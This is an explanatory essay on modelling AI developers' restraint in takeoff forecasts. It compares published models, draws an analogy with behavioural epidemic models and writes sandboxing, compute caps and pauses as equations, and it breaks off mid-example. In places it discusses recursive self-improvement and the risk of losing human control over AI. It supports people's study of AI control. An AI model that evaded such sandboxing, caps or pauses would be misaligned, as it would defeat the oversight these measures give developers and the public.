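# Modelling AI developers' restraint as a response to capability in forecasts of AI takeoff

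## What does it mean for restraint to be endogenous in a takeoff model?

Restraint is endogenous in a takeoff model when the model's own variables determine how much the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) hold back. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of human cognitive work to far exceeding human ability at nearly all of it. A takeoff model is a set of equations, usually run as a computer simulation, for estimating when that period will start and how long it will last. Most of the equations deal with chips, money and researchers, but developers also sometimes choose to keep an alarming system off the internet or put off training a stronger one. A forecaster can add such restraint by hand as a fixed assumption, or make it endogenous by letting it rise and fall with what the simulated developers see their AI do.

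### What goes into a takeoff model and what comes out

The length of a takeoff matters because legislators and safety researchers can react to what they see in the early years if it lasts a decade, but will have to rely mostly on what they had ready at the start if it lasts six months. The AI Futures Project argues in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that modelling also helps people argue clearly, because a model puts on paper the weighing of considerations that would otherwise stay in a forecaster's head, and anyone who disagrees with a number can change it and see what happens. It concedes that only some of its numbers are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

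Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has the arithmetic in a simple form. Davidson measures progress by "effective compute", the amount of computation that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. It is a product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The quantities multiply, so their growth rates add. In the model, researchers improve the algorithms and the chips, and investors supply the dollars.

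Davidson's best guess is that training an AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do a fifth of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. That is four factors of ten, though he finds anything from one to eight factors of ten plausible. He estimates that with human effort alone, the largest training runs would gain about half a factor of ten per year, so takeoff would last about eight years.

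Fuller models produce calendar dates for milestones as well as that duration. Since nobody knows the inputs well, forecasters run the simulation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges and report the spread of results. Davidson's simulations had a median duration of about three years, with a tenth of the runs finishing in under ten months and another tenth taking more than twelve years. These durations end when AI matches human professionals. He guesses that AI would then take less than a year to far exceed them.

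### How AI that helps to build AI speeds things up

The eight-year sum leaves out the work that AI can do. A better model writes code and runs experiments faster. Those experiments lead to better algorithms, which make the next model more capable on the same chips, and that model takes over a further share of the research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Davidson's full simulation includes bottlenecks that the eight-year sum ignores. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff in the simulation lasts about 12 years on human effort alone and about 5 years once AI automates research and parts of the wider economy.

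An example from Davidson, reproduced on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates why the effect is so large. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, so that one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose also that the easy discoveries run out, and by the time AI matches a human researcher, a doubling takes a hundred times more work, or 4 million researcher-years. Training such an AI requires so much computing power that the same machines could then run roughly 100 million copies of it. Davidson estimates that the next doubling would take about a month, though dividing 4 million researcher-years among 100 million copies gives about two weeks.

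The weak point is the assumption that 100 million researchers are 100 million times as useful as one. Training runs take months regardless of how many researchers there are, and chip factories take longer to build. Takeoff models therefore include a penalty for bottlenecks, and much of the disagreement between fast and slow forecasts is about how large that penalty should be.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development has already begun. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the codebase of Anthropic, the company that develops it, and that engineers there were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The pace of progress appears to have risen less. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research that autumn and estimated that the company was improving its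 models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and is 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment. Still, an eightfold increase in code alongside perhaps a doubling in the pace of progress is roughly what one would expect from a feedback loop limited by bottlenecks.

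The loop also gives developers a reason to hold back. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors entirely on its own, might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. The process that a takeoff model describes could therefore prompt developers to slow it down, and a model that omits this reaction is missing one of the effects of that process.

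### Exogenous and endogenous: the example of epidemics

A quantity in a model is exogenous if the modeller sets it, and endogenous if the model's other variables determine it. Epidemiologists have argued over this distinction for years, because infection depends on how often people meet, and people meet less when they fear infection.

An exogenous variable can change over time. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, count a model as exogenous even when contact rates vary, so long as the changes come from the modeller's judgement or an outside data series. A lockdown that a modeller schedules for day 40 is exogenous because it starts that day however many people have died. In an endogenous model, deaths reduce contacts, and contacts recover as deaths subside. Similarly, if a forecaster schedules a six-month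 pause in AI development for 2028, that restraint is exogenous because the pause happens even in runs where AI has barely improved and nobody has any reason to stop.

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, measured what the distinction does to a predicted curve. They took daily COVID-19 deaths from 19 US states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020 and fitted two kinds of model to each place. Both kinds move people through the same stages, from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead. In the conventional model the transmission rate stays at one value, β₀, throughout. In the behavioural models it falls as deaths rise, in the simplest version like this:

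transmission rate = β₀ × e^(−ζ × deaths per day)

The parameter ζ (zeta) measures how strongly people react to deaths. When ζ is zero, the formula becomes the conventional model. When it is 0.05, transmission falls to 61% of its starting value at ten deaths a day and to 8% at fifty.

In most places, the real death counts rose quickly and then fell slowly. The behavioural models reproduced this shape, while the conventional model's curve fell too fast after the peak. Raising ζ in simulations lowered the peak and lengthened the decline. The behavioural models fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places.

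The conventional model also underestimated how many people one infected person would infect in a wholly susceptible population. Its estimate was lower than the main behavioural model's in every location, typically by 1.26. It overestimated the share of the population that would eventually catch the disease, typically by about 3 percentage points and by nearly 8 in Wisconsin. Both errors arise because the model uses a single rate for the early weeks, when people behaved normally, and the later weeks, when they stayed at home. The fitted rate is therefore too low for the beginning and too high for the end. When Pant and colleagues fitted the conventional model to artificial epidemics with a known behavioural response, the same two errors appeared, and they grew as the response got stronger.

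As the researchers acknowledge, the behavioural models have an extra parameter to adjust, so their better fit is weaker evidence than it looks. New York is also an awkward case for these models, because deaths there rose and fell almost symmetrically even though people changed their behaviour drastically, and the conventional model fitted better.

Forecasting is a harder test than fitting past data, and Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, have the more persuasive result. They built a deliberately crude epidemic model with an endogenous response to deaths and compared its forecasts, up to 20 weeks ahead, with those that 61 other models had supplied to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Their model beat the median, but did much worse than the median when they removed the behavioural response. No other feature they tested mattered as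 much. They acknowledge that they designed the model with the benefit of hindsight. They also speculate that the lesson extends to other forecasts in which people react to what is being forecast, such as climate forecasts.

The two errors have plausible counterparts in AI forecasting. If developers were already holding back during the years from which a forecaster takes the trend, the forecaster will mistake a restrained pace for an unrestrained one, and progress will be faster than forecast once the restraint ends. If developers would hold back more as their systems became more alarming, a forecast that omits this reaction will predict the later stages too early.

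But the analogy with epidemics is loose in three important ways. Health departments publish deaths, whereas a new AI capability is visible first inside the company that has it, and perhaps only there for months. A person who stays at home gets some protection even if the neighbours go out, but a developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and is still exposed to whatever they build. Fear of an epidemic also fades as deaths decline, but AI capability does not decline, so restraint has to end for some other reason, either because safety work has caught up or because the developer has changed its mind.

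The strength of developers' reactions is also hard to measure. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan found that data from the first wave of an epidemic gave biased estimates of how strongly people respond, even with perfect death counts and a correct model, because the response lags so far behind the risk. AI takeoff has had no equivalent of a completed first wave, so any number for how strongly developers react is for now closer to a judgement than a measurement.

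### What counts as restraint

Restraint is a developer's choice to reduce risk by advancing, using or releasing AI more slowly or narrowly than it could. It has three main forms.

Sandboxing means running a model in an isolated environment with limited access to networks, tools and data. The developer can still study the model, but the tighter the isolation, the less of the company's own research the model can do. A capability cap limits how capable a model may be, or the inputs that would make it more capable, such as the amount of computation in a training run. A deployment pause stops the release of a model, while a development pause stops the training or improvement of models. During a deployment pause, the company can still use the unreleased model to build the next one, so AI can keep speeding up AI research even though customers see no progress. A takeoff model that treated the two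 kinds of pause as the same would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of their effect on takeoff.

Davidson's calculations happen to include an extreme case of sandboxing. He describes his eight-year figure, which assumes no contribution from AI, as roughly the pace of a world in which people used their AI systems only for demonstrations. In that world, training continues and the systems improve, but they do no work.

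Developers can also be slow for reasons other than restraint. The AI Futures Project lists limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as reasons the growth of inputs might slow. Training runs fail, and customers sometimes do not want the product. A useful test of restraint is whether the developer would have gone faster if it had believed there was no risk. By this test, a company that delays a release despite having enough chips to serve its customers is showing restraint, while one that delays because it lacks the chips is not, even if its announcement sounds cautious. Real decisions often mix restraint with other constraints, and outsiders will have trouble telling how much each contributed.

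The distinction matters for a forecast because shortages and restraint end differently. A developer short of chips cannot speed up until more are built, even if a competitor pulls ahead. A developer holding back by choice can quickly reverse that decision, and a competitor's progress is an obvious reason to do so.

Forecasters currently tend to leave developers' choice to hold back outside their models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A reader who thinks a slowdown is likely has to work out alone how it would change the forecast. To make restraint endogenous, a model needs a response rule, a function that gives the amount of restraint for each state that developers observe. The modeller then has to ask how restraint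 depends on what developers see, including how alarming a sign has to be and how long they take to act on it, and whether competition from developers who have not held back weakens the restraint of those who have.

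## What do current takeoff models assume about developers?

None of five prominent takeoff models includes developers who slow down because their AI has become alarming. In three of the models, the forecaster sets developers' resources in advance. In Davidson's 2023 model, investment responds to AI capabilities only by growing faster. In a model by the research group Epoch AI, an imaginary planner who cares only about consumption chooses how much to invest.

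Davidson's Full Takeoff Model comes from his report for Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI followed with *GATE* (2025), which puts AI development inside a model of the whole economy. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled only the period after AI has taken over AI research. The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has revised it since. The newest and smallest model, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, February 2026), has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

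| Model | What sets developers' effort | Headline forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Fixed growth rates, with a switch to faster ones once AI is useful enough | AI able to do all cognitive tasks in 2043 (median) |
| *GATE* | A planner who maximises consumption | AI able to do almost everything people can in 2034 (median inputs) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computing power fixed, no pauses | About a 60% chance that more than three years of progress fit into less than one |
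| AI Futures Model | Projected trends in computing power and staff | AI that outperforms the best human programmers in December 2031 (median inputs, first version) |
| METR | Projected trends in computing power and staff | AI able to do 99% of AI research and development in 2032 (median) |

### Hiring and chips on a timetable

Kwa's model is small enough to write out in full. Its central equation gives the speed at which AI software improves:

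speed of improvement in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

- S is the efficiency of AI software. When S doubles, the same chips do twice as much.
- L is the amount of human research labour.
- f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the rest, so each remaining task gets more of their time as f rises.
- C is computing power.
- α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) measure how much extra labour and extra computing power help. Both are below one, so doubling either input less than doubles research output.
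- β (beta) measures how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better.

A second equation turns better software into more automation:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

Here C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly further gains lead to automation. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% without reaching it.

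Round values from within Kwa's ranges can illustrate one turn of the loop. Suppose that AI can do 40% of research tasks at the start of 2026, and that α is 0.2, ζ is 0.7, β is 0.6 and v is 0.35. Over the year, software improves fivefold and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. That raises f from 40% to about 62%. Human labour has also doubled and is spread over 38% of the tasks instead of 60%, so each remaining task gets about 3.2 times as much labour. Together with the extra computing power, this raises research output about 2.5-fold. But improvements have become about 2.6 times harder to find, so the rate of software improvement falls slightly, from fivefold to about 4.5-fold a year. Without the extra automation, it would fall to about fourfold.

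In this example, computing power multiplies research output by 1.95, hiring by 1.15 and automation by 1.10, so most of the growth comes from buying chips and hiring people. Developers decide how much to do of each, but Kwa sets both in advance as timetables. Human labour (L) doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Computing power (C) grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. A developer that held back would have a lower L or C, but nothing in the equations lowers either one in response to the AI's capability. Kwa also gives ranges for the technical parameters but only one timetable each for labour and computing power. The spread in his results therefore reflects uncertainty about the technology but not about how much labour and computing power developers will choose to use.

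The AI Futures Project models research in more detail. It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In its three stages, AI takes over coding, then catches up with the best human researcher in research taste, then improves itself without human help. But computing power and human staff again follow projections made outside the model. When the project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its forecast date for superhuman coding moved later, and lower projections for the leading developer's computing power and staff accounted for about one year of that delay.

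### No pauses after full automation

Davidson and Houlden's model starts when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. From then on, research labour is proportional to software quality, since better software means more and better AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on r, the returns to software research. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last if r is above one, and more time if r is below one. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. When full automation begins, they expect software progress to be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

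Their scenario explicitly rules out restraint by assuming that nobody pauses to let humans understand what is happening, make sure that development is safe or assess legal risks. The fixed proportion between software quality and research labour is also an assumption about developers, though a less obvious one. It would no longer hold if a company moved half of its AI researchers to safety work.

In their scenario, Davidson and Houlden hold computing power constant after full automation, which they describe as a conservative simplification. This assumption resembles restraint, because a capability cap that stopped developers from adding chips but left them free to improve software would have the same effect. If their estimates are right, developers under such a cap could still make several years' worth of progress within a year.

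METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic led Davidson to reconsider the strength of this feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the other two slightly stronger. He is still unsure whether progress would accelerate after full automation, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back. All three links are technical, and the loop leaves out how a company's managers respond to the more capable AI, even though they decide whether it does the next round of research.

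### Investors who only speed up

The Full Takeoff Model comes closer to having a response rule. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives equations for the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each step's output determines the capital, computing power and automation available in the next, while workforce size and general productivity are external inputs.

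Investment depends on an event that Davidson calls "wake up", when companies and governments grasp how valuable AI could be. In his best guess, this happens once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Growth in the people and equipment devoted to hardware research then rises from about 4% to about 17% a year, and growth in the number of software researchers rises from about 20% to about 25%. Developers also start to devote a rapidly growing share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run.

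The simulated investors therefore react to capability, as a response rule requires, but only by increasing spending faster. Davidson's historical comparisons are also all cases of increased spending. To estimate how fast spending could grow, he looked at wartime munitions production and at American defence and space research after the Second World War. With a precedent for investors becoming frightened of what they were funding, he would have had a second threshold, beyond which spending growth falls.

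Davidson says his model ignores delays between developing and deploying AI, and he corrects for them by judgement. He personally gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 20 years, whereas the slowest tenth of takeoffs in the simulations last more than about 12 years. He also widened the fast end of the range to allow for sudden jumps in capability. Deliberate restraint could be one reason for a delay, but his adjustment for delays does not separate it from ordinary slowness.

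Davidson's forecast has proved sensitive to what developers do. The AI Futures Project notes that both computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected. Updating the inputs moves the model's date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Part of that shift comes from developers pushing harder than Davidson had assumed. I see no reason why overestimating how hard developers will push would matter less than underestimating it.

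### A planner who counts consumption and ignores danger

*GATE* is a partial exception because its investment doesn't follow a fixed timetable. Economists often simplify a model by imagining a "social planner", a single benevolent decision-maker who runs the entire economy. Epoch AI's planner divides output between consumption and investment, and divides the investment among chips, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital such as machinery. The planner tries to maximise the net present value of consumption, a total in which later consumption counts for less.

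This makes investment fully endogenous. If more computing power would allow AI to take over more work, the planner has a reason to buy it, because the automation raises output and some of the extra output pays for further chips. The model therefore calculates the growth rate of spending, whereas Davidson guessed it.

The high cost of expanding production quickly and a limited energy supply restrain the planner's investment. Epoch AI also offers an optional extension in which the planner doesn't know how much computing power it takes to automate a given share of work. The planner learns this from what happens, and Epoch AI expects the uncertainty to reduce investment in the meantime. This comes close to restraint that responds to observed capability, but the risk the planner responds to is that AI will disappoint and the money will be wasted. An unexpectedly capable system would therefore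 give the planner a reason to invest more, whereas a developer afraid of losing control of its AI might stop in response to the same system.

The planner's objective does not include danger. The paper's introduction does not list this omission among the model's limitations, although it does list refinements such as the choice between consumption and leisure. A second optional extension covers only the beneficial side effects of research. Investors who cannot capture all the benefits of their research do too little of it, and the extension lets users simulate this underinvestment. Harm to people outside the company would lead investors to do too much research, but Epoch AI offers no extension for that case.

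A modeller could add danger to GATE, for instance as a yearly chance that consumption collapses, and the planner would then sometimes choose to slow down. The result would still be a poor guide to what companies do, because the planner runs the whole economy and has no rivals who might release a better model. Epoch AI used a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, which is sensible in a model of economic growth.

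### Forecasts that hold only if nobody slows down

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event assuming something else is true, while an unconditional forecast gives the chance all things considered. "If nobody slows down, there is a 50% chance of this by 2028" is conditional. Without the first clause, it becomes an unconditional forecast, which is a stronger claim.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave their median dates for an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030, all "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". An appendix acknowledges that the project had previously been unclear about this condition. Its supplementary materials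 implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. In practice they had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed there would be no such slowdowns.

This makes the project's record harder to interpret. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved it earlier again. The forecasters had technical reasons for these changes, but a reader cannot be certain that all three dates are forecasts of the same thing.

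In the November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% even in their most aggressive set of simulations. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for an AI able to replace the best human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

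The November condition, no substantial deliberate slowdown, is looser than the one in August. A company that delays a training run by a month as a precaution is no longer going as fast as is technically feasible, but few people would call that a substantial slowdown. The same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would violate its own condition. This is consistent, because a forecast of what will happen without a slowdown can be an argument for one.

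Kwa attaches a similar condition to his results. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He explains what hitting a wall would involve and which parameter values would push the date past 2036, but he does not do the same for a deliberate slowdown.

### Why forecasters leave slowdowns out, and what it costs

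The AI Futures Project says it assumes no slowdown because a conditional forecast is more informative than trying to weigh the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. This convention helps legislators who are considering whether to require a slowdown, because they need to know what will happen without one. If the forecast already assumed that they would act, its dates would be later and action would look less necessary. The convention also separates two questions that require different expertise, since someone who knows how algorithms improve may know little about how boards and governments behave. Forecasters also have little data on how developers react to an alarming model.

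The last argument is weaker than it looks, because takeoff models already rely heavily on guesswork. Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses, and Davidson and Houlden say that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence their results. These forecasters handle uncertain quantities by running many simulations over a wide range of values, and they could do the same for restraint. Leaving restraint out amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess and assumes more certainty than a wide range would.

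The main practical problem is that people leave out the condition when they describe the forecast. The title of the November post, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, omits it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, sums up the forecast as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". His objections are technical, and adding the condition would not answer them. But a reader who saw only that summary would take the forecast as an unconditional prediction. Other commentators have been more careful, such as Mowshowitz (2026), who points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the dates will move later if companies or governments agree to limit the pace of development.

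A conditional forecast is also harder to check. If companies delay some training runs and 2027 ends without an AI that can replace the best researchers, the forecasters could say their condition failed, while critics could say the model was wrong. To settle this, someone would have to define "substantial" and estimate how fast progress would have been without the delays.

A forecast can include restraint without modelling it by describing more than one outcome. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario with two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which start from roughly the same premises, so a reader can see what difference restraint might make. But Kokotajlo and colleagues chose where the story divides, so the scenario does not give a rule for how likely a slowdown is at each level of capability.

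Readers could try to account for a possible slowdown themselves. The middle of the November range is a 50% chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028 if nobody slows down. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and that any slowdown would delay the milestone past the end of 2027, would multiply 50% by the 70% chance of no slowdown and get an unconditional forecast of 35%.

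That calculation is correct only if a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly. If developers react to what they see, slowdowns will be concentrated in the futures where AI is progressing fastest. Suppose that developers slow down in half of the futures that would otherwise have reached the milestone in time, and in a tenth of the others. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but the chance of reaching the milestone before 2028 is half of 50%, or 25%, instead of 35%. Both cases use the same published forecast and the same reader's estimate of how likely a slowdown is, so the ten-point difference comes entirely from how restraint depends on capability. A forecaster therefore has to model restraint within each simulated future and cannot correct for it at the end.

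## How can sandboxing, caps and pauses be written as equations?

A modeller can represent restraint with a variable u, the speed at which a developer advances its AI as a fraction of the fastest it could go, so u is 0 when development stops. Forecasts that assume no slowdown in effect fix u at 1. To make restraint endogenous, the modeller has to calculate u from something the developer observes. The natural choice is how far the AI's capability exceeds the developer's ability to keep it safe.

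### Distance above safety

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith describes a developer's position using two points on a single scale of AI capability. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has developed or deployed so far, and the safety range ends at the most powerful system it could develop or deploy safely. Safety research extends the range, and restraint keeps the frontier inside it in the meantime. Both depend on risk evaluation, which means finding out where the two points are. People can easily disagree about where the range ends, and Carlsmith allows that someone who thinks AI is safe by default might set no limit.

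Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, turn much the same picture into equations for a game between two rival firms. They call the end of the safety range the safety threshold, and define the distance above safety as

D = capability frontier − safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1, so while one firm leads,

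rate of change of D = speed of the leading firm − g

There is no risk of disaster while D is zero or below. Above zero, there is a hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) that never falls as D grows. A firm that pauses with D above zero is still in danger, because the danger comes from the model it has already built. It has to wait D/g for safety work to catch up.

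The top speed in this game never changes, which leaves out the way AI speeds up its own development. A takeoff model needs one more factor:

rate of change of D = V × m × u − g

Here V is the speed of progress when people do all the research, and m is the factor by which AI multiplies it. During takeoff, m grows, so the same u produces faster and faster progress.

### What each kind of restraint changes

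Capability caps and development pauses act directly on u, while a cap on computing power lowers u by limiting an input to research. Sandboxing and deployment pauses mainly affect other parts of the model.

| Restraint | What it changes in the model | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Lowers m, adds time before each new model is useful, raises the safety threshold | Training |
| Cap on computing power | Limits an input to research, which lowers u | Better algorithms |
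| Cap on capability | Sets u to 0 at a chosen level | Safety research, use of existing models |
| Deployment pause | Cuts revenue and user data, so computing power grows more slowly later | Internal research, possibly at full speed |
| Development pause | Sets u near 0 | Use of existing models and the danger from them |

Carlsmith counts limits on an AI's operating environment as safety progress, since a developer can safely handle a more capable model if the model has fewer ways to do damage. Sandboxing therefore raises the safety threshold. But an isolated model also does less research. If M is the speed-up from a model that researchers can use freely, and q is the share of its contribution that survives isolation, then

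m = 1 + q × (M − 1)

If half of a model's contribution remains, a model that would make research five times as fast makes it three times as fast. When q is zero, m is 1 and people do all the research, as in Davidson's world where AI systems are used only for demonstrations. Isolation also takes time. If a model takes six months to build and sandbox tests delay its successor by another month, u falls to six sevenths, or 86%.

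*How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for American regulation, includes a partial version of this. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so the rule slows development very little. When progress is fast, the old model is far behind, so the rule slows development most in the later stages of takeoff. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes such a lag into equations by replacing the current model's research productivity with that of an earlier model. In Gan's scenario, where takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, a 12-month delay requires a 21-month lag.

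A cap on computing power is easy to write down but weaker than it looks. Gan's equation for capability is

speed of progress = research productivity of the current model × (share of computing power in capability research × total computing power)^0.5

Because the exponent is 0.5, a developer that cuts its research computing power to a quarter still progresses at half speed. One of Gan's rules reduces the share for capability research from 50% to 7.7%, a cut of about 85%, but by this formula u falls only to about 39%. Gan also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so after about 16 months, 7.7% of the total would equal half of the original total. A cap on the share therefore allows more computing power as the total grows, unlike a cap on the amount. Neither cap stops people from finding better algorithms.

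A cap on capability research can also leak, because safety research can help capabilities too. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for capability research. It assumes that findings from the safety research would help capabilities about as much as spending another 5% on capability research.

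A deployment pause may leave u at 1 and could speed up development in the short run. In Gan's scenario, customers use 45% of a developer's computing power and capability research uses 50%. If the developer stopped serving customers and gave their share to research, progress would speed up by about 38%. The lost revenue would slow chip purchases only later. Regulators who want to slow development might therefore do better to require deployment, as the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum does.

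The project's version of a development pause is the extreme case, in which all computing power serves customers. Even then, u does not quite reach zero, because employees could still make existing models cheaper to run and companies might stockpile training data for when the pause ends.

Two pauses with the same u can affect safety differently, depending on how the computing power they free is used. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed if all of that power goes to customers, and at 2.16 times its usual speed if the freed research capacity goes to safety work. A model with a fixed g would leave out this roughly fourfold difference in g.

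*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, divides the risk into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use and accumulates month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model and accumulates with each gain in capability. A pause removes step hazard, while state hazard continues and shrinks only as safety knowledge grows. The paper also assumes that computing power grows during a pause, so a developer that returns to full speed after a year has four times as much and advances about twice as fast as it would have from the same point without the pause. A model that only shifts the old capability curve a year to the right will therefore overstate the delay.

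The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. With safety research at its usual rate, a pause early in Gan's 18-month takeoff lowers the total risk, but one that starts after about month 16 raises it. By then the model in use is already dangerous, and little development remains that could benefit from new safety knowledge. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when takeoff does.

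### Three response rules

The simplest response rule has a threshold:

u = 1 below a set capability, and u = 0 at or above it

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a scheme of this kind. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers hear of the result and pause related work too. They resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

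A developer can decide when to pause by checking only whether its model is above the capability limit, but to resume it also has to know what its safety work has achieved, because a limit that never moves will turn into a permanent ban. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues elsewhere in the same series that it is misleading to imagine one big pause followed by an unrestrained race. He prefers checks that recur at each new level of capability, with a realistic way of passing them. An equation can represent this by making the limit depend on safety progress or, more simply, by putting the threshold on D.

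Crossing the threshold can also redirect work instead of stopping all of it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that when automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move resources into spreading existing capabilities or making further automation safer. A modeller would represent this as a drop in u and a rise in either deployment or g.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) argues formally for a limit that changes over time. In the model, a firm scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad and cannot scale it back down. People learn about the technology both by using more of it and by waiting. The regulator knows at most as much as the firm, and the firm is more willing to gamble than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm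 may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as information arrives. The intuition is that a firm that chooses to go slower than the cap keeps open the option of stopping, which also suits the regulator. The proof concerns learning about a danger, but they say it extends to cases where waiting also gives people time to reduce the danger.

A proportional rule replaces the sudden stop with a gradual one:

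u = 1 − c × D, kept between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how strongly the developer reacts. The developer needs much better information to follow this rule, because it has to know how large D is, not just whether D has crossed a threshold. Several thresholds, each triggering a tighter restriction, can partly approximate the rule. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally favoured separate thresholds for separate purposes, such as closer scrutiny, extra safeguards or a halt to development.

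Gan's ceiling on risk works in a similarly gradual way. The regulator sets a maximum hazard rate, and the developer goes at full speed until it reaches that maximum. After that it goes at

speed = (ceiling × e^(safety knowledge) − state hazard) / step hazard

where both hazards are measured before counting the protection from safety knowledge. More knowledge allows a higher speed. If the state hazard uses up the whole allowance, the speed is zero. If it exceeds the allowance, even a complete stop breaks the rule until safety research has caught up. In Gan's scenario the full-speed path stays under the ceiling for 13 of its 18 months, so nearly all the braking comes late. The AI Futures Project thinks that is when a slowdown is most valuable, both because the risk is higher and because smarter AI can help with safety research. The difficulty is that somebody has to observe the hazard rate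 itself. The project would have outside assessors estimate it, and it admits that such estimates are subjective and that companies would press the assessors for low ones.

Under an incident rule, a developer stops for a fixed time after an accident. If accidents happen only while development is running, the average speed is

average u = 1 / (1 + accidents per year of development × length of each pause in years)

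Two accidents a year and a six-month pause after each would give an average u of 50%. This rule requires the least information, because the developer has to notice accidents and doesn't have to estimate the risk of future ones. But the developer learns how far it has overshot only from the damage, and D can grow for a long time before an accident happens. The AI Futures Project insists on assessing risk in advance because a single failure could be irreversible. An incident rule makes sense only if small accidents reliably come before large ones.

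### What it costs to keep the same margin

The numbers in the following example are invented and come from no published model. Suppose that capability advances by 4 units a year when people do all the research at full speed, and that the safety threshold rises by 2 units a year. With AI help, then,

rate of change of D = 4 × m × u − 2

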